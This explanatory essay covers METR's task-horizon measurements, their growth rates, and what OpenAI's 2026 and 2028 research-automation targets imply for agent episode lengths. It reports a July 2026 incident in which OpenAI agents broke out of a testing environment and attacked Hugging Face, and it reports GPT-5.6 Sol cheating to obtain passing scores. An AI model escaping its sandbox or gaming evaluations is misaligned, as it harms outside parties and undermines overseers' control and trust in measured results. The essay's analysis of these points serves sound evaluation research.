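# How long AI agents' training and evaluation episodes must become: developer target dates and task-horizon growth

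## What do a task horizon and an episode length measure?

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a terminal, until it finishes its task or someone stops it. Developers train and test agents by having them attempt tasks and scoring the results. An episode is one such attempt, from the instruction to the final score. The common measure of agents' ability is a different length, the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in 2025. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Time horizons have grown fast, and some developers have set target dates for systems that do research with little human help. Whether episodes must grow to match depends on how episode length relates to the time horizon.

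Task horizons and episode lengths are both given in hours, but they are less directly related than the shared unit suggests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act autonomously. By May 2026 the longest horizon on METR's chart was about sixteen hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a figure that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discussed in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. That figure does not imply that the model ever ran for sixteen hours, or that Anthropic trained it on sixteen-hour episodes.

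An agent can also run for longer than its task horizon. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours, long enough to build an app like the chat service Slack. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from about that time, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an error range from under 2 hours to just over 20. Both figures can be right, because a horizon depends on how often an agent succeeds, which the length of a run doesn't show.

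### How an agent learns from an episode

Agents get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The developer supplies a task, such as repairing a bug in a program, and a computer environment to work in. The model writes a command, the environment runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. This continues until the model ends the attempt or reaches a limit. A scoring program then checks the result, for example by running tests on the repaired code, and assigns a numerical reward. The training software adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes, so that choices from high-scoring attempts become more likely and choices from low-scoring ones less likely. The process then repeats with new tasks.

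If a model makes four attempts at the same repair and two pass, the update favours what the model did in those two over what it did in the others. A score given only at the end of an episode is an outcome reward, and it applies to everything the model did in the episode, including mistakes it later corrected. A developer can also score a step or a part of the episode, which gives an intermediate reward. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of an episode's many actions caused its result.

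An evaluation episode has the same task, attempt and score as a training episode, but no update. METR points out that anything a program can grade automatically could therefore also serve as a training environment. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

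When METR runs an evaluation, it limits how many tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) and how much clock time the agent can use. It considers how long a person would need only afterwards, when it turns the scores into a horizon.

### How METR computes a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer tasks, which takes about eight hours, is to write custom graphics processor code to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

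For most tasks, the researchers paid skilled professionals to make timed attempts, known as human baselines, and took the geometric mean of the successful ones as the task's human time. (Successful attempts of 2 and 8 hours would give 4 hours, where an ordinary average gives 5.) They estimated the human time for 21 tasks without baselines. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, the researchers set a pass threshold that represented human performance.

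The last step is to fit a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The logarithm makes the step from one hour to two count as much as the step from eight to sixteen. The curve is a logistic one, an S-shape that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, $t$ is the task's human time, and $h$ and $\beta$ are two numbers that the fit chooses for each model. When $t$ equals $h$ the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls away as tasks lengthen. In a post on how modelling choices affect the results, METR (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at any other success rate $p$:

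$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For 80%, the bracketed term is one quarter. In an invented example to show the arithmetic, a model makes 40 attempts at each of five task lengths.

| Human time of the task | Successes out of 40 | Success rate | Odds of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 36 | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 30 | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
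| 16 hours | 10 | 25% | 1 to 3 |
| 64 hours | 4 | 10% | 1 to 9 |

Every fourfold increase in length divides the odds by three, so a logistic curve passes exactly through all five points. Its 50% horizon is 4 hours and its slope is ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.79. The 80% horizon is 4 hours multiplied by (1/4) to the power 1/0.79, or about 42 minutes. The same model's horizon therefore depends heavily on the success rate required. The 80% horizon in this invented data is 5.7 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which is realistic because Kwa and colleagues found a difference of four to six times.

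Extrapolated to a 99% success rate, the formula gives a horizon of 44 seconds, although the shortest task in the table takes 15 minutes. METR declines to publish such figures and estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths.

Real data do not fit the curve exactly, so a model's horizon also depends on its results on much shorter and longer tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* attributes this to the model's failure on every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. Failures on very easy tasks can raise the 50% horizon while lowering the 80% horizon, because they flatten the curve. When METR refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which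 it had not, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. A horizon is a good summary of a model's successes, but because it is a fitted number, it should not be read as the model's actual success rate on tasks of that length.

At the task length given by its 50% horizon, a model's chance of success is 50% on average, but it can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

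### Four lengths for one task

An agent's work on a task has at least four lengths, and only the first appears on METR's chart.

Human time depends on the task and on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues tested repairs from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's baseliners resemble the contractors, since they start without background knowledge of the project. Human time is also measured in working hours, so sixteen hours is two working days. A work-month is about 167 hours, or roughly a week of clock time for a machine that runs continuously. METR also requires the parts of a long task to depend on each other. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each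 repair exposes a new fault.

Running time is the clock time of an episode, including waits for tools and experiments. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but it doesn't publish exact times because they vary so much with the company serving the model and the agent's set-up. The number of tokens generated more directly measures the model's own work and largely determines how much computation the episode uses. The number of actions counts the commands, file edits and other steps the agent takes to affect its environment. METR attributes much of the agents' speed to their taking fewer actions than people, since they can often write in one go what a programmer builds up by trial and error.

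The eight-hour graphics-processor task shows how these lengths can differ. The human time below is METR's. The other numbers are invented and assume a model that writes 50 tokens per second unless the row lists another speed.

| Episode | Human time | Actions | Tokens generated | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent finds a working design at once | 8 hours | 60 | 150,000 | 90 minutes (50 writing, 40 waiting for tools) |
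| The same episode at 100 tokens per second | 8 hours | 60 | 150,000 | 65 minutes |
| The agent tries four designs before one works | 8 hours | 240 | 600,000 | 6 hours |

Human time is the same in every row because it is a property of the task. Faster servers change only the running time, and they cannot shorten the 40 minutes the agent spends waiting for its code to compile and run. The less efficient agent needs four times as many actions and tokens for the same result. If both agents pass, the task counts equally toward each one's horizon, but the less efficient agent's episode is much longer for anyone who has to pay for it or learn from it.

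Failed episodes make a task horizon an even weaker guide to episode length. The horizon is calculated from success rates, but a developer has to run every episode, including the failures, and may want to learn from all of them. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and found that OpenAI's o1 had abandoned the task too early in 16 of 32 cases, while GPT-4, an earlier model, had kept repeating actions that did not work in 12 of 31. An agent that gives up early ends its episode well before a successful agent would finish, while one that keeps repeating failed actions may run until it hits the limit.

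### From a target date to a training episode

An estimate of future episode lengths has to pass through several of these measures in turn. It starts from a date. OpenAI, for instance, has said that it is making strong progress towards a model, due by March 2028, that can advance research on deep learning and alignment, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend.)

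A developer's target date can be used to infer how long, in human working time, the tasks are that the planned system would have to handle. This assumes that a researcher's work divides into tasks of definite length, and that horizons keep growing at roughly the measured rate until that date. It is also less clear what a horizon measures when it reaches months or years. METR notes that most months-long human tasks involve collaboration, whereas every task in its suite is self-contained. It also leaves open whether an agent with a three-year horizon would replace a person who gets a manager's feedback for three years or one who works entirely alone.

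Converting the human time into the agent's running time then requires a ratio between the two. The conversion assumes that a ratio observed on tasks lasting a few hours still holds for tasks lasting weeks, in which waiting for experiments may take up a different share of the time.

Estimating the length of training episodes from running time requires assuming that a model learns to do long tasks only by attempting tasks of that length. But a model may learn from shorter tasks and carry the skill over, or a developer may split a long task into pieces and score each one. In either case, a system could do a month of research in 2028 without having trained on a month-long episode. This assumption affects the answer more than any other because, if it is false, training episodes need not lengthen as fast as task horizons do.

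Finally, the length of an episode implies how much computation and calendar time it takes and how much feedback it gives. The simple estimate assumes that computation and time grow in proportion to episode length, and that the reward arrives once, at the end. An episode ten times as long would then take ten times as much computation and time and still return a single score.

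## What have developers said they will build, and by when?

In a livestream on 28 October, OpenAI (2025) said it aimed to build two systems to help with its own research: an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said the intern would use a significant amount of computation to speed up OpenAI's human researchers. He described the later system as "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it a "legitimate AI researcher".

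Pachocki said the dates might be quite wrong, and Altman recalled that OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably". Neither said how long the two systems' tasks would be. Altman wrote on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors, but that could equally mean many agents working at once or one agent working for a long time.

### Task lengths in the 2025 statements

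Pachocki considered human time a good way to track progress, and he put the models OpenAI already had at about five hours. His evidence was that they matched the best contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition.

His five-hour figure is not a METR time horizon, since he gave no success rate, and contest problems are specified much more precisely than most research. METR's time horizon for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, was less than half as long. Nine days after the livestream, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said only that AI could now do software tasks that take a person "more than an hour". The statements are compatible, but a projection starting from five hours is more than two doublings ahead of one starting from one hour.

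Pachocki expected the length to keep growing rapidly, though he gave no rate. He attributed the growth partly to better algorithms and partly to larger-scale training, including more computation for the model while it works on a problem. He thought the computation used on a problem could still grow by orders of magnitude, since it would be reasonable to use entire data centres for a scientific breakthrough.

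OpenAI was vaguer about longer tasks. It expected systems "soon" that could do tasks that take a person days or weeks, and said it did not know how to think about tasks that would take centuries. Altman had made a similar remark in the livestream about tasks of five years or five centuries. In these statements, OpenAI did not specify how long a task the 2028 system should be able to handle.

### The research intern

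By March 2026, the definition of the intern included a task length. Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days. On 6 September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the target. The definition in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman repeated the claim at the company's developer conference later that month, as Constantin (2026) reported in *We now have an AI research intern*.

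OpenAI's definition is narrower than the word "researcher" might suggest. If a task is well-defined, somebody has already chosen the question and decided what would count as an answer. Human direction allows a person to correct the agent along the way. The definition requires only some of the tasks to take a few days. If "a few" means three eight-hour days, the longest tasks would take about 24 hours of human time, but the definition doesn't include a success rate, so it can't be compared directly with a 50% time horizon of 24 hours.

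Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. Heaven's report weakens part of this objection by showing that OpenAI did not invent the "few days" in September to fit its results. But OpenAI didn't publish a pass mark, and many of its figures measure how much its researchers use agents. For example, the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computation a day by mid-August.

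The longest tasks for which OpenAI's text gives a result are four to eight hours long, which is also shorter than the definition requires. A person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful ones. This is evidence that agents can do up to a day of human work with some help, but it doesn't establish that they can do several days of work alone.

Some OpenAI researchers were already enthusiastic before the announcement. In July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told the technology news site The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Brown is well placed to judge, but he works for the developer, and his preference could be based mainly on short tasks.

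### The automated AI researcher

OpenAI has not given a comparable length for the second target. In the livestream, Altman said it was more useful to set this goal and "define what that means" than to look for a definition of artificial general intelligence that would satisfy everyone. However, the closest he and Pachocki came to defining the goal was the phrase about larger research projects.

Journalists interpreted the target differently. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took it to mean AI that handles entire research projects by itself. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, added that the system could set its own research questions. This would be a large change from the intern, but it is Kahn's interpretation. OpenAI's September description does not include it, and says the automated researcher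 works "under human supervision".

OpenAI's wording has also become more cautious. In October 2025, Pachocki spoke of a "fully automated AI researcher". In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028, AI systems working in tandem with OpenAI's researchers may do "a significant fraction" of the company's research. They added that they did not want a future in which everything is entirely automated.

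The two wordings can imply very different task lengths. Suppose a project takes 400 hours of human time, or ten work-weeks, and people can divide it into 20 tasks of 20 hours each. Agents complete 16 of these tasks, while people do the other four, choose what to try next and check the results. The agents have done 80% of the task hours, which is surely a significant fraction, but no agent has handled a task longer than 20 hours. To deliver the same project autonomously, a system would have to handle all 400 hours, including the decisions that connect the tasks.

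Heaven described the 2028 target as a system of many agents, which Pachocki compared to a research laboratory inside a data centre. One agent might plan the project and give the others shorter tasks, so no single agent would necessarily work through all of it. But Pachocki also wanted systems that could work indefinitely and coherently, as people do, so at least part of the system would have to keep track of the project for as long as it lasted.

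I infer from ordinary usage that "larger research projects" take longer than the intern's few days, probably weeks or months. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

OpenAI wrote in September that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Altman and Pachocki had argued in June that OpenAI would need AI systems working alongside its researchers to make sufficient progress on alignment. In the livestream, Pachocki said that complete specifications become difficult to write when systems think for a very long time about problems at or beyond the edge of human ability. So if the 2028 system does alignment research, its tasks will be longer than the intern's, and some will also be harder to specify, since the intern's tasks are well-defined by definition.

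### Targets, forecasts and extrapolations

The Information called Pachocki's dates a "very specific prediction" the day after the livestream, but he had introduced them as internal goals. A company can sensibly plan around a goal date that it may well miss, whereas a forecast states what someone expects to happen. An extrapolation continues a past trend and is only as reliable as the assumption that the trend will hold. OpenAI has stated goals, forecasts and extrapolations.

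| What OpenAI described | Kind of statement | Date | Human time of the tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated research intern | Target, which OpenAI declared met | September 2026 | Up to a few days |
| Automated AI researcher | Target | March 2028 | Not given |
| AI systems doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research | Forecast, with "may" | March 2028 | Not given |
| Systems that can do longer tasks | Forecast | "Soon", as of November 2025 | Days or weeks |
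| Medium or perhaps larger scientific discoveries | Forecast, which Altman called plausible | By 2028 | Not given |
| Continued rapid growth in task length | Extrapolation | Not given | From about five hours in October 2025 |

None of the statements about 2028 includes a task length, and the forecast of tasks lasting weeks has no firm date.

### How pauses could move the dates

OpenAI has already interrupted some training that its 2028 target may depend on. In July 2026 a swarm of its agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that supplied computing environments for training, and later restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

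A second restriction followed on 7 August, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its new model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities and required researchers to run it in more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of graphics processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calculated that the increase made up for about 85% of the decrease.

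These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the processors in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total processor use fell by only about 2%. Most of the computation moved to other models, so research overall slowed much less than work on the most capable model. The effect on the 2028 target depends on how much of the remaining work requires Astra-class models.

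Two weeks is a small part of the 29 months between the livestream and March 2028, and OpenAI still reported "strong progress" towards the date in September. A longer slowdown could matter much more. In an essay that Kahn discusses, Pachocki wrote that he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had established shared safety standards. He also expected AI progress to be increasingly limited by confidence in monitoring. Developers monitor agents partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and Pachocki thought this method was becoming less reliable.

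Pachocki also wrote that the strongest case for quickly training much smarter models was the need to build defensive systems. Kahn calls this circular, since the proposed protection against powerful AI is more powerful AI. Pressure to slow down has also come from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which has called on the industry to slow development so that AI does not reach the point of developing its own successor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

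In November 2026 Pachocki made a more specific proposal, summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He suggested limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Developers would agree not to train models past a given limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes Altman supporting common limits, but points out that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. It therefore does not cover the reinforcement learning that follows, and differences in data and in how models divide up text make scores hard to compare between developers.

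Such a limit could delay the automated researcher for much longer than the summer pause did, because it would last until developers reached the milestone. Pachocki thought that AI-driven research could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He also thought that AI would help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up with those advances. If he is right about both and developers adopt his proposal, they will reach the limit before they reach the milestone that would lift it. Without an agreement, the same advances could bring the automated researcher sooner.

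OpenAI qualified its aims again in November, writing in a second *Research acceleration* (2026) that its reporting should not be read as "an intention to pursue full RSI". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors with little human help. This doesn't withdraw the March 2028 target, because an automated researcher that works under human supervision could fall short of full RSI.

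A slowdown could reduce what a system can do by the target date, even if the date stays the same. For example, if time horizons were doubling every four months, a six-month halt would mean one and a half fewer doublings. The horizon in March 2028 would be about 35% as long as it would have been without the halt.

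## How fast has the measured task horizon grown?

The four-month doubling time in that example is one of several estimates. METR's own estimates range from about seven months to less than three, depending on the models and tasks they cover. Horizons grow less than fourfold in a year at the slowest rate and about seventeenfold at the fastest.

Kwa and colleagues published the first estimate in March 2025, finding that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post about the same work, explains that task length is a sensible measure of progress because agents seemed to fail more often from struggling to string many actions together than from lacking the skill for any single step.

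To calculate a doubling time, METR takes the models at the frontier when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons:

$$\ln h = a + b\,d$$

Here $h$ is a model's 50% horizon, $d$ is its release date, and $a$ and $b$ are the height and slope of the line. The doubling time is $\ln 2 / b$. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. METR says an exponential trend fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear trend or a hyperbolic one (growth that speeds up towards infinity at a fixed date). The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data can't settle the shape of the trend. METR's comparison also predates most of the models that matter for a projection to 2028.

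### Time Horizon 1.1 and the choice of start date

In January 2026 METR released a second version of its measurements, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The tasks it removed or changed were mostly ones with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. METR then measured 14 models again. Six of them show what changed:

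| Model | Release | Horizon on the first suite (minutes) | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Confidence interval on 1.1 (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
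| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The old models' horizons fell and the new models' rose, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the suite. METR also changed the software that runs the agents, but this had a smaller effect overall. On the same tasks, the new software lowered Opus 4.5's horizon from 289 minutes to 270 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164.

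The doubling time depends even more on the start date than on the tasks. With the same task suite, METR's estimate is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Measured from 2019, using the old estimates for the earliest models, it is 196 days, the same as before.

The two versions of GPT-4 in the table help explain the difference. They came out nearly eight months apart but have almost the same horizon. From the first version to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about 6.5 times in 986 days, or once every 151 days. Starting from the second version removes 237 days of almost no growth and shortens the doubling time to 116 days. (METR's figures are lower because it fits a line to all the frontier models, not just two.) A fit that starts just after a flat stretch will always show faster growth than one that includes it. Starting later also leaves fewer models to fit, and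 METR gives no confidence interval for its 89-day doubling time.

However, there is some evidence that growth really did speed up. In August 2025, before the new suite existed, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. The research organisation Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of AI ability, including METR's time horizon. All three are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, and programs can check the answers automatically, which suits reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that work with less checkable results may not have sped up in the same way. A recent start date is therefore probably the better guide for software tasks, provided that whatever caused the acceleration continues, but a weaker guide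 for research in general.

### Measurements near the limit of the suite

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. METR says the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. This hardly changes the growth rate. A 20% cut to Opus 4.5's horizon would remove about a third of a doubling from the 6.5 doublings since GPT-4, which would lengthen the doubling time by about 5%.

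The correction was small compared with the uncertainty about the newest models. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR can put an upper limit on a model's horizon only with tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, the longest of which take people about 30 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." His colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to about 8 hours or 20. Becker remembered the estimate as 14.5 hours, probably its value before the correction.

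By then, METR (2026) had described the expanded suite as nearly saturated in its progress report for February. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart at 16 hours or more, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. A result at the limit of the suite can't show whether growth has sped up. A true horizon of 16 hours would put Mythos Preview less than half a doubling above Opus 4.6, while 48 hours would put it two doublings above. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes how people online excitedly took the result as a sign that AI was "taking off".

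Cheating also makes the horizon hard to measure. In some attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, meaning that it got a passing score without doing the task as intended. METR's June 2026 estimate of the model's horizon is 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures, 71 hours if METR leaves them out and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

The measured horizon can depend heavily on how researchers count cheating. Suppose a model makes 40 attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which it passes 12 honestly, cheats on 12 and fails 16. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the researchers drop those attempts (12 out of 28), and 60% if cheating counts as success. The horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, is below 16 hours under the first two rules and above 16 hours under the third. Few tasks are that long, so under the third rule the horizon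 depends mostly on how far the fitted curve extends past the data.

Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would have failed every time without cheating, which is too harsh if it sometimes cheats on tasks it could do. Leaving the attempts out assumes it would have done as well as in its honest attempts, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. The highest figure includes work the model did not do. METR normally has several people review suspicious runs and change the scores where necessary. The lowest figure is the safest of the three to compare with earlier models, and the only one below 16 hours. The lowest and highest figures are more than 4.5 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of growth at four months per doubling.

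### The November 2026 update

METR addressed the lack of long tasks in its next update, on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models' capabilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America, the new suite has tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. It also has more open-ended tasks, including tests of judgment on which models did worse than people.

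*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work-week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. If the work-week figure is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, then the 50% horizon is about 40 hours.

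This is sooner than the older trend implied. In April, Lee calculated that models would reach week-long tasks some time in 2027 if the horizon doubled every six or seven months. The measured horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to about 40 hours for Astra in September, which is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about four months per doubling. The two results come from different suites, so part of the increase could come from the change of tasks.

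Another estimate gives a similar task horizon for today's best models, 30 to 40 hours. It comes from a chart that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, based on Anthropic's internal index of model ability, and which Naam reproduces in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The estimate is weaker support than it looks, because converting an index score into hours relies on how earlier models' scores lined up with their METR horizons.

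The doubling times published so far are as follows.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Data behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 7 months (196 days) | 3.6 times | Models since 2019 on the first suite of 170 tasks; confidence interval 162 to 223 days |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | Models since 2023 on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1; confidence interval 107 to 161 days |
| 89 days | 17 times | Models since 2024 on the same 228 tasks; no interval given |
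| About 4 months | 8 times | The figure that press reports give for METR's chart before November 2026 |
| About 3.6 months (110 days) | 10 times | METR's update of November 2026, with much longer tasks, as Faisal reports it |

Newsroom America and Faisal both attribute the four-month doubling time to METR's original chart, but the figure published with that chart was seven months. Four months is close to the later result for models since 2023.

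The November figure is also within the confidence interval of that result, so it doesn't show that growth has sped up again. It doesn't support the 89-day trend either, under which horizons would have grown 17-fold in a year instead of tenfold. My central estimate of the doubling time for software tasks is about four months. Three months is possible if the fastest recent period is typical, and seven if growth returns to its earlier rate.

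### Errors in the human times

All of these horizons depend on METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people, and these estimates are least certain for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks of at least eight hours in Time Horizon 1.1, only five had times measured from people's attempts. METR estimated the times for the other 26.

METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (29 November 2026), ErnestScribbler instead allowed for the small number of attempts behind many of the times, for failed attempts, and for tasks that nobody completed, whose times are rough estimates. This widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14% but changed doubling times by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

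The horizons themselves were less stable. People differ in how fast they work, and if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Astra's 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time would stay the same, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down (the $a$ in the formula) without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of growth.

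METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task lengths, which lowers the measured horizons. If two people finish a task in four hours and two others give up after ten, METR records four hours, although a typical person would evidently need longer. Accounting for the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious, since it would change the slope. Suppose METR's estimates were right for short tasks but twice as long as they should be for tasks of several hours. Opus 4.5's horizon would then be too long by one doubling while GPT-4's was correct. There would be 5.5 doublings between them instead of 6.5, so the doubling time would be about 18% longer than it seemed. ErnestScribbler points out a possible error in the other direction that the public data can't rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the times for those tasks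 would be too short compared with the times for easy tasks, and the true growth would be faster. ErnestScribbler asks METR for the data needed to check this. AI wrote practically all of ErnestScribbler's analysis code, but the code is published, so others can check the results.

An additional problem is that METR's 80% horizons are probably too long. METR's curve gives the chance of success on a task of typical difficulty for its length, but tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty. If a model has an 80% chance on a typical task, its chance can be at most 20 percentage points higher on an easier one, but up to 80 points lower on a harder one. Its average across all tasks of that length is therefore likely to be below 80%. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that this makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. Naam gives Mythos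 Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours, which a tenfold cut would reduce to 24 minutes. The same cut would shift forecasts by only about a year, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings.

The 80% horizon can also move differently from the 50% one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% success, but that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. Its 50% horizon was almost eleven times as long as its 80% horizon, well outside the usual range. METR still finds very similar trends at the two levels over the whole series. It cautions in its note on limitations that the 80% figures are not fully independent of the 50% figures, because the curve has too few parameters to fit both levels separately.

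*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that models should be compared with people, who also fail long tasks. Its measure is the task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. This length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. But it is set by the point where the model's and the testers' success rates cross, and both rates fall as tasks get longer. When the two curves are nearly parallel, a slight improvement in the model can move that point a long way, so the faster growth doesn't mean that the model improved three times as fast.

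### Objections to the tasks

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin rejects the measure more fundamentally, arguing that it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. His first objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR lists the main differences from ordinary work: a program can score every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment stays the same unless the agent changes it. Kwa and colleagues also rated their tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

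METR agrees with much of this. Its chart page says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It defends the trend by noting that it found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting levels. In a comment published by Transformer, the site that ran his article, Witkin replied that those fields are not independent evidence. He said that many of their human completion times are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, that the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and that developers train their models heavily for all of them. I think he is right that agreement between such benchmarks can't show how well agents handle messy work. It is better evidence that agents are improving quickly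 at well-specified work.

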